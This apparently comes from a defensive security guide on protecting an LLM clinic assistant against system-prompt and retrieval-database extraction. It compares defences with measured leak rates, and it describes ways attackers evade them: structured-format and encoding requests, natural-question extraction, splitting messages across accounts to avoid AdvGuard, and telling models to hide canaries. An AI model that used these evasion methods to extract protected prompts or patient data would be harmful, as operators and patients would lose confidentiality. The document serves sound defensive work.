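| Content | What a reader could do with it | When a leak is serious |
|---|---|---|
| Passwords, keys and connection details | Log in to the systems behind the assistant | Whenever they still work |
| Personal data | Learn private facts about someone | Always |
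| Limits and permissions | Try to exceed them | If only the model enforces them |
| Rules that people can satisfy by lying | Give the answers that get them what they want | If cheating harms somebody else |
| Tool names and inputs | Write planted instructions that name the right tool | If the tool can release data or do damage |
| Original working methods | Build a rival product | If rivals can use the same model |
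| Advice on tone and format | Imitate the assistant's style | Rarely |

The names of the clinic's appointment and messaging tools are less sensitive than a working key but more sensitive than advice on tone. A patient who knows them can do little more than she could by asking for an appointment, but they would help an outsider write a more effective referral letter.

The rules for urgent cases don't fit OWASP's position well, because software can't check whether a patient really has chest pain the way a bank's software can check the size of a transaction. These rules work better if patients don't know them, and someone who lies to get an urgent appointment takes it from a sicker patient. Even so, hiding the prompt would only slow cheating, because a determined patient can infer some of the rules from the assistant's answers.

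## Which defences reduce extraction, and by how much?

The clinic can't take its rules for urgent cases out of the context, because the assistant needs them to decide who gets an early appointment. It also needs a patient's letter when she asks about it. A developer can still tell the model to keep the text confidential, screen incoming questions, limit what the search returns, or check replies before users see them. Researchers have tested all of these defences. Most greatly reduce extraction by attacks that don't take the defence into account, but there is much less evidence about attackers who plan around it.

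### Instructions to keep the prompt confidential

The easiest defence to add is a sentence in the system prompt that forbids disclosure. Jawad and Brunel (2025), in *PSM*, measured how much this helps on three small OpenAI models. They attacked 30 synthetic system prompts, written for uses such as customer support and education, with each of the 59 requests in the Raccoon catalogue. A model judge counted an attack as successful only if the reply contained a paraphrase of the whole prompt. The table gives the average success rate per request.

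| Defence | GPT-5-mini | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 59% | 27% |
| Decoy instruction | 39% | 41% | 32% |
| Plain rule against disclosure | 28% | 51% | 11% |
| Filter on replies | 18% | 3% | 5% |
| PSM | 8% | 5% | 4% |

The plain rule cut the extraction rate by more than half on GPT-4o-mini but made little difference on GPT-4.1-mini, so developers should retest it whenever they change models. The decoy, a false instruction placed before the real ones, made GPT-4o-mini leak more often. The filter, which blocks any reply that shares five consecutive words with the system prompt, worked well except when the requests also asked for an answer in another language. For those requests, the rates with the filter were 32%, 48% and 11%, not far below the 35%, 59% and 17% with no defence.

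Prompt Sensitivity Minimization (PSM) adds a short text, called a shield, to the end of the system prompt, where models tend to give instructions more weight. It searches for a more effective wording of the shield.

1. A language model writes five candidate shields.
2. The software tests each shield with 50 attack requests and a set of ordinary questions.
3. It shows the model the ten best shields so far, with their scores, and asks for five better ones.
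4. It repeats this for up to ten rounds.

The score to minimise is

score = leakage + 100 × max(0, 0.9 − utility)

leakage = (1/10) × ln(e^(10r₁) + e^(10r₂) + … + e^(10r₅₀))

where each r is the share of the system prompt's words that one attack recovers in the right order. The leakage formula gives most weight to the most successful attack, but it also rewards a shield for weakening the others. Utility compares the shielded assistant's answers with reference answers from GPT-4o, and a value of 1 means they are as close as before. A shield with a utility of 0.85 gets a penalty of 5, which no reduction in leakage could make up for.

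The search can stop once utility reaches 0.9 and leakage falls below 0.65. This is a fairly loose target, because if 49 attacks recovered nothing, the remaining one could recover 64% of the prompt and leakage would still be low enough to stop.

PSM also did well when the requests asked for another language, with extraction rates of 9%, 6% and 3%. But these are averages over single requests, and an attacker can send all 59 in the catalogue. At 8% per request, an average of about five still work on each system prompt. The successes might be concentrated on a few badly protected prompts or spread across nearly all of them. Jawad and Brunel don't report how many prompts resisted all 59 requests, which the clinic would need to know.

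The defence seems to affect ordinary users little. Utility stayed between 99.7% and 114.8% of its original value on the two sets of prompts tested. However, this measure relies on embeddings and might barely change if the assistant told a patient to fast for eight hours instead of twelve, so the clinic should check such answers directly. It would also have to pay for the search, which sends about 2,500 attack requests for one system prompt, plus the ordinary questions.

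### Spelling the rule out

Sahu and colleagues tried a simpler way to improve the wording, asking a reasoning model to rewrite each system prompt once and turn a general statement about confidentiality into explicit rules. In their example, a sentence calling a key strictly confidential became four numbered rules, which told the model not to reveal any part of the key, not to acknowledge that the key exists, to refuse requests that would lead it to do either, and to put these rules above all other instructions.

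They then repeated the requests for the system prompt in particular formats. The averages here are calculated from their results for seven models.

| Requested format | Average success before | Average success after | Range after, by model |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOML | 77% | 30% | 7–61% |
| YAML | 75% | 37% | 4–63% |
| Gitignore file | 67% | 23% | 0–63% |
| JSON | 53% | 17% | 4–57% |
| Leetspeak | 44% | 12% | 0–65% |
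| Base64 | 13% | 1% | 0–4% |

The rewriting cut the average extraction success rate by at least half in every row, and it adds only one step before release. But it helped some models far more than others. On Gemini-2.5-flash, the success rate with YAML fell from 61% to 4%, while on GPT-4.1-mini it fell only from 96% to 63%. Llama-3-8B became slightly more likely to leak in leetspeak.

An attacker can also try several formats. For four of the models, the study's totals appear to be the share of system prompts that leaked in at least one structured format, such as TOML or JSON. After the rewriting, the totals were 11% for Gemini-2.5-flash, 43% for GPT-3.5-turbo, 67% for GPT-4.1-mini and 76% for Llama-3-8B.

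Sahu and colleagues did not test whether the stricter rules made the models less useful. A patient who asks what information the assistant holds about her is entitled to an answer, but a model instructed not to acknowledge certain text may refuse to give one. GPT-OSS-120B both rewrote the prompts and judged the leaks, so having people check the rewritten prompts would make the results more convincing.

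Their success rates can't be compared with those for PSM, because they counted partial disclosures as leaks and Jawad and Brunel did not.

### Looking for a pattern across messages

A filter that checks one message at a time can miss an attack spread over several. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) presents AdvGuard, which also examines how messages relate to one another. AdvGuard runs outside the model and sees only the user's side of the conversation.

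1. A classifier gives each message a risk score from 0 to 1. AdvGuard blocks the message if the score is above 0.8.
2. If the message passes, AdvGuard compares its embedding with those of earlier messages in the session and links it to the closest one, provided they are similar enough.
3. Linked messages form a group, whose score is the sum of the similarities along its links. A group of 30 messages has 29 links, so an average similarity of 0.7 gives a score of 20.3.
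4. Once a group has at least 30 messages, a statistical test checks whether its score is unusually high compared with other groups.
5. If it is, a small neural network examines the pattern of links and decides whether the group looks like extraction or like ordinary work, such as repeated edits to a text. If it finds extraction, AdvGuard refuses the rest of the session.

Nayan and colleagues tested AdvGuard by mixing requests from four attacks into streams of ordinary messages. It detected 91% to 100% of the attack requests and wrongly flagged at most 3.4% of the ordinary messages. It added an average of 33 milliseconds per message.

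They also placed AdvGuard between an attacker and four open models and compared it with other defences. The attacks were PLeak and LeakAgent, which trains a model by trial and error to write extraction requests. The ranges below cover both attacks and all four models.

| Defence | How it works | Prompts recovered exactly | Word overlap, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 73–95% | 91–98 |
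| Sandwich | Protective instructions before and after the user's message | 22–93% | 68–92 |
| Output filter | Removes leaked text from the reply | 0–19% | 34–66 |
| Prompt obfuscation | Replaces the prompt with a form that is harder to extract | 0–4% | 13–61 |
| PromptKeeper | Tests replies for leakage and rewrites suspect ones using a dummy prompt | 0–1% | 12–37 |
| AdvGuard | Blocks suspicious messages and sessions | 0–1% | 12–52 |

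AdvGuard almost eliminated exact recovery, but some content sometimes still leaked. When LeakAgent attacked Qwen2.5, for example, the word overlap was still 52. PromptKeeper did about as well overall. Nayan and colleagues stress that AdvGuard doesn't need to see the system prompt or the replies, but this matters mainly to an outside security supplier, since the clinic already has both. PromptKeeper also needs statistics about how likely the model was to produce each reply, which a company that hosts a commercial model may not provide.

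AdvGuard's pattern detection starts only after 30 related messages, which is too late for many attacks. The request for TOML takes one message, the request followed by a complaint takes two, and PLeak's test on live applications used four. Against these attacks, AdvGuard depends on its classifier. In one test, the classifier alone detected at least 95% of hostile messages. In a second test, it detected only 69%, and it wrongly flagged 11.5% of ordinary messages in one set of conversations and 18.3% in another.

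Those false positives also cast doubt on the low rates for the full system. The classifier can block a message by itself, so adding stages should never reduce the number of wrongly blocked messages. Yet the reported rates fell from 11.5% to 0% and from 18.3% to 3.18% when the other stages were added. Nayan and colleagues may have scored each stage separately, in which case the full system would refuse ordinary users more often than reported.

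### Four ways to protect retrieved documents

AdvGuard protects system prompts. Qi and colleagues tested four defences for knowledge bases against the six attacks in their benchmark. One works before the search, one during it, and two while the model answers.

| Defence | Where it works | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Query blocking | Before the search | A language model reads the question and rejects it if it seems malicious |
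| Similarity threshold | During the search | The application drops chunks that score below a minimum similarity |
| Refusal instruction | While the model answers | A system prompt tells the model not to reveal raw or private text |
| Summarising | While the model answers | An added instruction asks for only as much of a summary as the question needs |

Query blocking stopped most queries from five of the attacks because they contained an explicit command to copy the retrieved text. It failed against IKEA, which uses natural questions with no such command. If someone asks a clinic's application which tablets to avoid before a scan, the question doesn't show whether they are preparing for the scan or collecting the clinic's procedures. A better classifier wouldn't solve this if it still read each question separately.

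The refusal instruction reduced copying and successful queries for most attacks, but it had the same weakness against IKEA, whose questions led to paraphrased answers that seldom triggered a refusal.

The similarity threshold exploits a different weakness. DGEA and the random-embedding attack produce strings of tokens that don't resemble any real document, so even their best matches score poorly. In the medical dialogues, their similarity scores clustered around 0.2, compared with about 0.4 for IKEA and CopyBreak. The next table gives retrieval effectiveness out of 100, averaged over four datasets.

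| Attack | No defence | With a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| DGEA | 60.9 | 24.0 |
| Random embeddings | 56.9 | 28.7 |
| CopyBreak | 26.5 | 22.4 |
| IKEA | 24.5 | 31.3 |
| Random tokens | 20.3 | 11.2 |
| Random text | 11.7 | 6.0 |

IKEA's score went up, but the attack may not have recovered more, because the score is the number of distinct chunks divided by the total retrieved, and a threshold reduces both. Suppose 50 queries to the clinic's assistant normally retrieve 200 chunks, 49 of them distinct. If a threshold cuts this to 100 chunks, 31 of them distinct, the score rises from 24.5% to 31% even though the attacker gets 18 fewer distinct chunks. IKEA may also have used the empty results to avoid unproductive topics.

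### Why a high threshold isn't the answer

Qi and colleagues varied the threshold. A threshold of 0 changed nothing, because nearly every chunk retrieved scored above 0. At 0.3, the random attacks and DGEA became much less effective, but IKEA and CopyBreak became only slightly less effective. At 0.5 or 0.7, retrieval effectiveness was close to zero for nearly every attack.

The search also missed many relevant documents, and it missed more as the threshold rose from 0.3 to 0.7. This happens because IKEA's questions resemble those of real users and so get similar scores. Suppose a patient's question about her tablets scores 0.42 against the fasting leaflet, which contains the answer but uses different words. A threshold of 0.5 would exclude the leaflet, and the assistant would have to answer without it or say that it didn't know.

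These values don't transfer directly to the clinic, because another embedding model may give the same question and leaflet a very different score. The clinic could collect a few hundred real questions, check which chunks each one needs, and raise the threshold only until useful chunks start to disappear. That would probably stop queries made of meaningless tokens, but not carefully worded questions in ordinary language.

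### Summaries hide wording better than facts

Summarising changes what the model does with the search results, not the search itself. The benchmark's test on Vietnamese medical questions shows the difference. Both measures are out of 100, and word overlap compares the replies with the retrieved text.

| Attack and measure | No defence | Threshold | Summarising |
|---|---|---|---|
| DGEA, retrieval effectiveness | 39.5 | 19.5 | 41.0 |
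| DGEA, word overlap | 99.0 | 100.0 | 12.9 |
| IKEA, retrieval effectiveness | 24.2 | 22.2 | 23.5 |
| IKEA, word overlap | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.1 |

The threshold halved what DGEA retrieved, but the model still copied whatever text it received. With summarising, the search found as much as before, but the model copied little of it. Because the two defences act at different stages, a developer could reasonably use both.

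A low overlap score doesn't show that the facts are safe. If the assistant summarises another patient's letter by saying that she has kidney disease, it discloses the letter's most sensitive fact without copying a sentence. Summarising protects a book's text much better than it protects a diagnosis. It could also remove details that patients need, such as an exact dose. Qi and colleagues discuss the loss of useful documents under the threshold, but they give no comparable result for ordinary questions under the other three defences.

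Another defence, SAGE, uses a language model to reword the whole knowledge base before anyone searches it. On the Harry Potter and Pokémon datasets, it reduced the average similarity in meaning between replies and the original text to 53.1 out of 100, lower than either summarising or the refusal instruction did. Because SAGE is designed to keep the content, the reworded text can still reveal a diagnosis.

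Qi and colleagues consider rewriting too expensive for large collections. They estimate that rewriting the 517,000 Enron emails would cost $6,097 and take over ten days. Rewriting the clinic's 1,000 chunks would cost only about $2 to $12, based on the estimated costs per record for the medical dialogues and the Enron emails. The main expense would be a clinician's time to check that the rewritten procedures were still correct.

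### A live alarm

The red team's canaries can also protect a live application. *Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes CanaryRAG, which adds made-up strings to the retrieved chunks each time the application builds a request. A normal answer shouldn't contain these strings, so if one appears in the reply, the model is probably copying the chunk, and CanaryRAG stops the reply.

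Models usually send a reply to the user a few tokens at a time, so CanaryRAG has to detect a canary before the user sees it. It divides the reply into short blocks and releases each block only after checking it together with the next, which also catches a canary split across two blocks.

With this method, the canary's position affects how much text leaks. Suppose the model starts copying a 300-token chunk with a canary in its last ten tokens, and each block has 20 tokens. The user would receive 260 tokens before the reply stopped. Canaries near the beginning of a chunk, or several spread through it, would reduce this leak.

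An attacker who knows about the canaries could tell the model to leave out unfamiliar strings or encode its whole output. CanaryRAG therefore runs a second version of the request in parallel, hidden from the user. This version keeps the attacker's instructions but adds a task that requires the model to print the canary. If those instructions make the model suppress or encode the canary, it will probably be missing or altered in the hidden reply, and CanaryRAG will raise an alarm.

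| Message | Canary in the visible reply | Canary in the hidden reply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | Absent | Present | The user gets the answer |
| Simple command to copy | Present | Present | Alarm |
| Command to copy without the canary | Absent | Absent | Alarm |
| IKEA's natural question | Absent | Present | The user gets the answer |

The result in the last row follows from the design, because a paraphrased answer looks normal in both versions. Xie and colleagues exclude such attacks from their target, arguing that they reproduce the documents much less faithfully. That is reasonable for a company worried about someone rebuilding its knowledge base, but not for a clinic worried about a single diagnosis, which a paraphrase can still reveal.

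According to Xie and colleagues, CanaryRAG let attackers recover far fewer chunks than earlier defences did, with negligible effects on ordinary tasks and response times. Running two requests per question must still use more computing, even if it takes no longer. CanaryRAG could also block a legitimate quotation, because if a patient asks for the exact wording of the fasting leaflet, the model may copy the canary with it. The clinic could avoid this by adding canaries only to letters and internal procedures.

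### Screening both questions and replies

Coşğun and colleagues tested SNAPRAG against applications that moderated both incoming queries and outgoing responses. SNAPRAG recovered between 50.7% and 96.3% of the passages, compared with 68.5% to 96.9% without moderation, and remained the best attack on four of the five targets. Moderation evidently helped on some targets, but it seems to have made almost no difference at the top of the range.

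One possible reason is that moderation models generally look for harmful content, such as threats or instructions for making weapons. A paragraph from a scientific paper isn't harmful, even if the user has no right to copy it. A general moderation model would have the same difficulty with the clinic's procedures. The clinic would need a filter that compares each reply with the retrieved chunks, and even that could miss a translation or an encoded copy.

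### What if the attacker knows about the defence?

A defence can look much stronger than it is if the attacker in the test doesn't know about it. For example, a threshold cut DGEA's effectiveness by more than half, but an attacker who suspected a threshold could switch to natural questions, as IKEA does, and lose very little effectiveness.

| Defence | Did the tested attack adapt to it? | What an informed attacker could try |
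|---|---|---|
| PSM | No, though the search for the shield had not used the test attacks | Search for a request that works with the shield in place |
| Rewritten rules | No, the requests were the same as before | Other formats and wordings |
| AdvGuard | Partly, since the attacks received its refusals, but they were not designed to evade it | Fewer than 30 related messages, or several accounts |
| Query blocking and refusal instruction | IKEA avoids explicit commands by design, but the other attacks do not | Natural questions |
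| Similarity threshold | No | Queries close to real documents |
| Summarising | No | Questions about facts instead of wording |
| CanaryRAG | The threat model includes attackers who know the canaries | Natural questions |

Nayan and colleagues exclude attackers who use several accounts. They concede that an attacker could spread messages across identities or paraphrase them, but argue that this would take more queries and make it harder to build on earlier replies. That seems right for an attack that takes hundreds of messages. But that extra difficulty offers little protection against an attack that needs only a few, because someone with five accounts could send 20 related messages from each and never reach the 30 that AdvGuard needs.

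PSM has a similar gap. Its shield is fixed, so an attacker can keep trying requests until one works, or use an automated tool like JustAsk to learn from the failures. Jawad and Brunel say that protection may not extend to new types of attack, and they leave attacks over several messages to future work.

The clinic's red team can test this by attacking the defended assistant twice with the same query budget, first without knowing how the defence works and then after reading the shield or the filter's settings. If the success rate rises from 2% to 30%, most of the protection depended on the attacker not knowing how the defence worked. The team also needs to try the attacks on an undefended copy of the assistant, because an attack that fails there too is not evidence that the defence works.

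### How many alarms would be real?

A detector with low error rates in testing can still produce mostly false alarms in use if few queries are hostile. Suppose the supplier of the clinic's assistant also serves many other clinics and handles 100,000 queries a day, 50 of them hostile. If its detector catches 95% of hostile queries and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary ones, it will flag about 48 hostile queries and 1,000 ordinary ones each day.

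- True alarms: 50 × 0.95 = 47.5, or about 48.
- False alarms: 99,950 × 0.01 = 999.5, or about 1,000.

Only 4.5% of the alarms are real. At three minutes each, one day's alarms would take 52 hours to review. When attacks are rare, the share of real alarms depends heavily on the false-positive rate.

| False-positive rate | False alarms per day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 3.4% | 3,398 | 1.4% |
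| 1% | 1,000 | 4.5% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 32% |
| 0.05% | 50 | 49% |

Tests often understate the share of false alarms because they contain many more attacks than real traffic does. Nayan and colleagues mixed four attacks into WildChat, a collection of real conversations, making one message in ten hostile. AdvGuard detected 98% of the hostile messages and wrongly flagged 3.4% of the others, so about 76% of the messages it flagged were hostile. If only 50 messages in 100,000 were hostile, that share would fall to 1.4% at the same error rates.

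How much false alarms matter depends on what happens after each one. If the assistant withholds one reply and invites the patient to rephrase her question, 1,000 false alarms a day may be tolerable. If the detector ends the session, as AdvGuard does when it finds a suspicious group of messages, the patient may have to phone the clinic instead. The supplier could wait for several alarms from one account before acting. That would remove many false alarms, but not all, because a patient whose way of writing triggers the detector once will probably trigger it again.

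The 5% of hostile queries that the detector misses are a greater threat to the system prompt than to the knowledge base. If each query has an independent 5% chance of passing, an attacker who sends 50 has a 92% chance of getting at least one through, and one may be enough to extract the system prompt. An attacker who sends 1,000 queries to copy the knowledge base would get about 50 through, and these would retrieve at most 200 of the clinic's 1,000 chunks.

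Real attempts aren't independent, because an attacker who finds a wording that passes can use it again. If that wording works reliably, all the remaining queries might pass, and only a limit on queries per account would slow the attacker down.

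## How do findings become changes to the application?

When a red team reports a leak, the developer can often stop sending the leaked text to the model. Filters and account limits leave that text in the context, where a reworded prompt may still extract it.

Suppose the clinic's team has found a serious leak. A tester logged in as one invented patient and asked about a rare blood disorder. The reply included two sentences from a letter about another invented patient and that letter's canary.

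### From one reply to a finding

An ordinary bug report lists steps that reproduce the fault every time, but a model may leak a letter on one run and not on the next. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) notes that AI flaws often exploit this randomness and fall outside traditional threat models, which makes them harder to classify, report and fix. The clinic's team therefore reports the leak at once, then repeats the question in 50 new conversations and adds the results to the report.

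| Item in the report | The clinic's entry |
|---|---|
| Who could do this | Any patient with an account |
| Message | One ordinary question, with no request to copy anything |
| Letter present in the context | 50 of 50 runs |
| Letter disclosed in the reply | 14 of 50 runs |
| Source | One chunk of a letter about another patient, identified by its canary |
| Cause | The search doesn't check who is asking |

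The measured leak rate is 28%, but with only 50 runs the true rate could plausibly be from 17% to 42%. The figure above it in the table matters more for the fix. The same wording normally retrieves the same chunks, so the other patient's letter was in the context in all 50 runs, including the 36 in which the reply looked harmless.

The team should also test reworded versions of the question. If 12 of 20 versions retrieve the letter, a real patient with the same disorder could easily receive it without attempting an attack. The clinic then has to search the live assistant's logs for letters that went to the wrong person, because the fault may already have caused a data breach. In the meantime, it can remove the old letters from the knowledge base. This stops the leak the same day, though patients temporarily can't get answers about their own letters.

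### Which leak to fix first

A red team usually has more than one finding to rank by severity. SecureFlag's training page *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM* rates exposed text from informational, when it holds no secrets or security rules, to critical, when it holds passwords or the application relies on its secrecy to control access. Microsoft's severity scale for AI systems has a category for flaws that let an attacker infer the text sent to a model. It rates these flaws by how sensitive the data is, and counts them only if the attacker can be confident enough of the result.

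The clinic's findings might rank like this:

| Finding | Leak rate | Who could obtain it | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working key to the appointment system | 2% | Any patient | Same day |
| Another patient's letter | 28% | Any patient | Same day |
| A patient's notes, through a planted referral letter | 4% | An outsider whose letter the clinic files | Within days |
| Rules for urgent cases | 40% | Any patient | Next release |
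| Advice on tone | 90% | Any patient | Perhaps never |

The order of fixes depends little on the leak rate. An attacker can repeat a question that works 2% of the time until it works, and one success reveals the whole key. The clinic should replace the key first, because deleting it from the tool description doesn't stop people from using copies they already have. The leak rate is more useful for ranking findings of similar harm.

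Microsoft's condition about confidence makes sense for a guess about what a model received, but the clinic should apply it cautiously. A patient who reads a stranger's diagnosis may not know whether the model made it up, but the stranger is still harmed if the diagnosis is true.

Someone also has to be responsible for each fix. For every attack on an MCP application, Rostamzadeh and colleagues assign a primary defence at the earliest point where someone can prevent the attack, and a secondary defence that limits the damage if the first fails. For example, a malicious tool may appear harmless until a registry approves it, so the application that runs it needs its own checks.

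They give the company that trains the model the main responsibility for prompt leakage. That is not much use to the clinic, which can't retrain the model but can decide what goes into the prompt.

### Taking text out of the context

The 2026 edition of OWASP's guide assumes that any model can be fooled. It advises developers to harden the application around the model to limit the damage a fooled model can do, Cyber Security News reports. OWASP's advice not to rely on a system prompt staying secret now covers all hidden context, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

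Credentials are the easiest case because the application carries out each tool call and can add the key then, so the model never needs it. The application should also take the patient's identity from her login. If the model fills in the patient number, a user may be able to get it to enter another patient's.

Many rules can move into code too. OWASP recommends that software outside the model make authorisation checks, and that these checks be deterministic and auditable. It also recommends separate agents for tasks that need different levels of access, so the clinic would give patients one assistant and receptionists another. The rules for urgent cases are harder to move, but code could send every urgent booking to a nurse for confirmation. A patient who had learned the rules would then gain less by lying.

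To prevent leaks like that of the letter, the application needs to check permissions when it retrieves documents. OWASP's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses* recommends labelling documents by who may read them, keeping different groups' documents strictly apart in the search database, and keeping tamper-proof logs of what the search returned. FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, warns that databases that store embeddings may lack robust access controls and audit logs, so the clinic may have to build some of this itself.

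If the application checks permissions before ranking, a patient gets the four best chunks that she is allowed to read. If it instead picks the four best chunks and then removes the forbidden ones, a patient whose question resembles three strangers' letters gets only one chunk, and she may infer from the thin answer that the letters exist.

A permission check can't fully protect the clinic's internal procedures, because the assistant has to use them to answer patients who aren't supposed to read them in full. The clinic can only limit what it sends to the assistant. It could write a version of each procedure for patients and leave the original out of the knowledge base. *Data Leakage*, by the security company CrowdStrike, says the best way to prevent a leak is never to take in the data.

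Tools often return far more than the model needs. Suppose the diary tool returns all of Thursday's 40 appointments, each with a name, date of birth, phone number, reason, doctor and time. That puts 240 items into the context, most of them private. If the tool returned only the 12 free slots, each with a doctor and a time, it would add 24 items, none about a patient.

The clinic's application already keeps each patient's stored notes separate, but it also needs to delete old ones. RAND's *Memory Management, Delete When Able, Encrypt or Purge Stored Prompts and Results* recommends disabling, encrypting or purging stored memory once nobody needs it. Deletion seems the safest of these for old notes, because an application that can still decrypt a note can still put it into the context.

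### Checking what goes out

Some private text has to stay in the context, so the developer also needs to control where it can go. Rostamzadeh and colleagues describe the application that hosts the model as the last programmable control point before a tool call. The clinic's application could refuse to send messages to any address outside the clinic, even when the model's output includes a good reason to send them. It could also reject a translation request that contains more than the sentence the patient wanted translated.

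The market for products that do this is immature. Rostamzadeh and colleagues compared 13 defences and marked six as covering prompt leakage, but they judged each by its design and didn't measure how well it worked. They also found persistent gaps at the host application, where the clinic would want these checks.

A channel is easier to close when nobody needs it. Invicti notes that OWASP's 2026 entry on handling output now names auto-fetching renderers, software that loads an image or other outside content as soon as a reply refers to it. The clinic's chat page doesn't need outside images, so the developer can turn them off and allow links only to the clinic's own site. Other channels may remain, though, as in ChatGPT's leak through domain-name lookups. After the change, the red team should try to send its canaries out by every route it can think of, not just the one that worked before.

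Incoming documents should also be checked for planted instructions. Forcepoint X-Labs, a security research group, catalogued ten planted instructions in real use in April 2026, according to Wiz's *OWASP LLM top 10*. Some were in text that people couldn't see, such as white letters on a white page. OWASP advises using tools that detect hidden text and validating every document before it enters the knowledge base. Hidden-text detection won't catch an instruction in plain sight, but a person reading the document might.

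### Three fixes for the leaked letter

The clinic's developer could respond to the finding by adding a sentence to the system prompt, filtering replies, or checking permissions at retrieval. The results below are invented to illustrate how each change might perform in a retest of 50 runs.

| Fix | Letter in the context | Letter disclosed | How it could still fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| New instruction not to discuss other patients | 50 of 50 | 3 of 50 | Another wording, a follow-up message or a new model version |
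| Filter that compares replies with the retrieved letters | 50 of 50 | 0 of 50 | A translation or paraphrase |
| Permission check before ranking | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | A letter with the wrong patient's label |

The instruction takes a minute to write and is worth adding, but some models still leaked often in tests of similar rules. The filter matches the permission check in this retest, but 50 runs of one question can be misleading. For example, if a patient asked in Polish whether anyone else had the disorder, the reply might give the diagnosis without repeating any phrase from the letter. The filter would also have to know whose letter it was, or it would stop patients from quoting their own.

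The developer can test the permission check on every pair of account and chunk, because it involves no model and gives a yes or no for each pair. With 40 test accounts and 30 letters, there are 1,200 pairs, and a program can check all the answers against a list of who should have access in seconds. Nobody can test a model's behaviour that way, because there is no limit to the questions people might ask.

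The remaining weakness is the quality of the labels. A letter about a mother and her baby may need two labels. A scanned letter may have none, or a receptionist may file it under another patient with the same name, and the software, working as designed, will then show it to that patient. So the clinic should also keep the instruction and the filter, which are no longer the main protection but may catch a mislabelled letter.

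### Query limits

A limit on messages slows extraction but doesn't stop it. Random retrieval would recover 95% of the clinic's chunks in 748 queries, which takes eight days at 100 queries a day from one account.

| End of day | Queries sent | Expected coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 33% |
| 2 | 200 | 55% |
| 3 | 300 | 70% |
| 8 | 748 | 95% |

Real searches produce more repeats than random draws, so a real attacker would need longer. But someone with ten accounts could send all 748 queries in a day. The limit also doesn't prevent the two leaks at the top of the clinic's list, since one question can produce the letter and a few dozen may produce the key.

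SecureFlag argues that rate limits give the developer time to detect and stop an attack, but this works only if someone checks the logs. If the clinic reviews them once a month, a limit of 100 a day doesn't protect the knowledge base. Even with a daily review, an attacker may have extracted a third of the chunks by the time of the first review. A limit of 20 a day would lengthen the attack from eight days to 38 and would probably bother few patients.

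The clinic could also count the distinct chunks each account retrieves instead of its messages. A patient who asks ten questions about one blood test will mostly retrieve the same few leaflets, while someone copying the collection has to keep retrieving new ones. An alert at 100 distinct chunks would fire after 25 queries at the earliest, however the queries were worded. An attacker could stay under this limit too by using many accounts, but would need at least ten to collect all 1,000 chunks.

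### What the Singapore Challenge's results support

IMDA ended its report on the Singapore Challenge with six recommendations for developers. It did not test any of them by attacking the same application with and without the recommended change, but some of its results are relevant to whether developers need them.

| Recommendation | What the developer would do | What the results show |
|---|---|---|
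| Intent classifier | Screen each message for its real purpose, in the light of the whole conversation | Indirect questions worked, so there is a need; no result on whether a classifier meets it |
| Instruction hierarchy | Mark the system prompt as having authority over the user's text, and perhaps train the model to respect the marks | Testers succeeded by imitating administrators; no comparison with and without marks |
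| Checked tool calls | Have separate software approve each call before it runs | Strong support for the need |
| Repeated-run tests | Send the same prompt many times, with small variations | Direct support |
| Output filters | Check replies for exact, encoded and paraphrased secrets | Keyword filters were not enough; no result on the broader kind |
| Hardening per language | Train, tune and red-team the application separately in each language | Support for separate testing; no result on training |

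The best evidence supports running each test repeatedly. One English question took 58 tries to work, so a tester who stopped after 50 would have called it safe.

IMDA proposes three measures for checking tool calls: removing text that imitates a tool call from the user's message, rejecting any call that didn't originate inside the application, and having a separate layer compare each call with the application's policies. The first two would not have stopped the published Vending Machine attacks, because the user typed no tool call. The model made a genuine call itself, based on a false price drop. Only the third measure could have stopped them, by looking up the real price and comparing it with the customer's balance.

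The Genie-MCP application shows how that third measure, a check outside the model, can fail. Its check limited the folders that testers could open, but it tested only the path as written, not where the path led, so a shortcut in a permitted folder could lead to a forbidden file. Software checks give the same answer every time, so a flawed check will repeat its mistake. These checks need code review as much as the model needs red-teaming.

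IMDA says that marking instructions "blocks authority manipulation". Nothing in the Challenge shows this, and it conflicts with the finding by Ye and colleagues that a passage's style can outweigh its role tags. Marking instructions takes little effort and may help, but "blocks" is too strong.

The results also give some reason to doubt the classifier and the output filter. Testers got past GPT101's keyword filter and guard model by asking for the password in altered form. IMDA's versions would be better because the classifier would learn from slang and informal speech in several languages and the filter would look for paraphrases, but they may still not be good enough.

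Most types of attack succeed more often in regional languages, which is a good reason to test every language the application supports, including messages that mix two languages, as IMDA suggests. The higher success rates don't show that further training in Khmer or Lao would close the gap, and training would cost far more than testing. A clinic that rents its model probably can't train it, but it can ask native speakers to write attacks the way patients talk.

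### What a clean retest proves

After the fix, the team sends the original question again. If the letter's disclosure still depends on the model, as it does with the instruction, the team needs many runs. Suppose the prompt leaks with probability p on each run. The chance of seeing no leak in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest leak rate that the result leaves plausible:

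p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

| Runs without a leak | Upper limit on the leak rate, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

So 300 clean runs put the leak rate of that prompt below about 1%, because a prompt that leaked 1% of the time would pass such a test slightly less than one time in 20. If the letter leaks once in the 300 runs, the upper limit rises to about 1.6%, and the team should report that figure rather than rerun the test in the hope of a clean set.

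A leak rate below 1% may still be too high. If 2,000 patients a year asked the question and the application leaked 0.9% of the time, 18 of them would receive part of a stranger's letter.

The result also applies only to that prompt, in the version of the application that the team tested. The application may respond differently to the same question in Polish, or to a follow-up message. If a developer edits an instruction until the saved question no longer extracts the context, other wordings may still extract it. The red team should therefore keep some wordings to itself and use them only for retests.

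For the permission check, 300 runs would mostly waste tokens. The team has to confirm that the letter no longer appears among the retrieved chunks, go through the 1,200 pairs, and check that the letter's own patient can still ask about it. The last test is easy to forget, but it is needed because a search that returned no letters to anyone would pass the other two.

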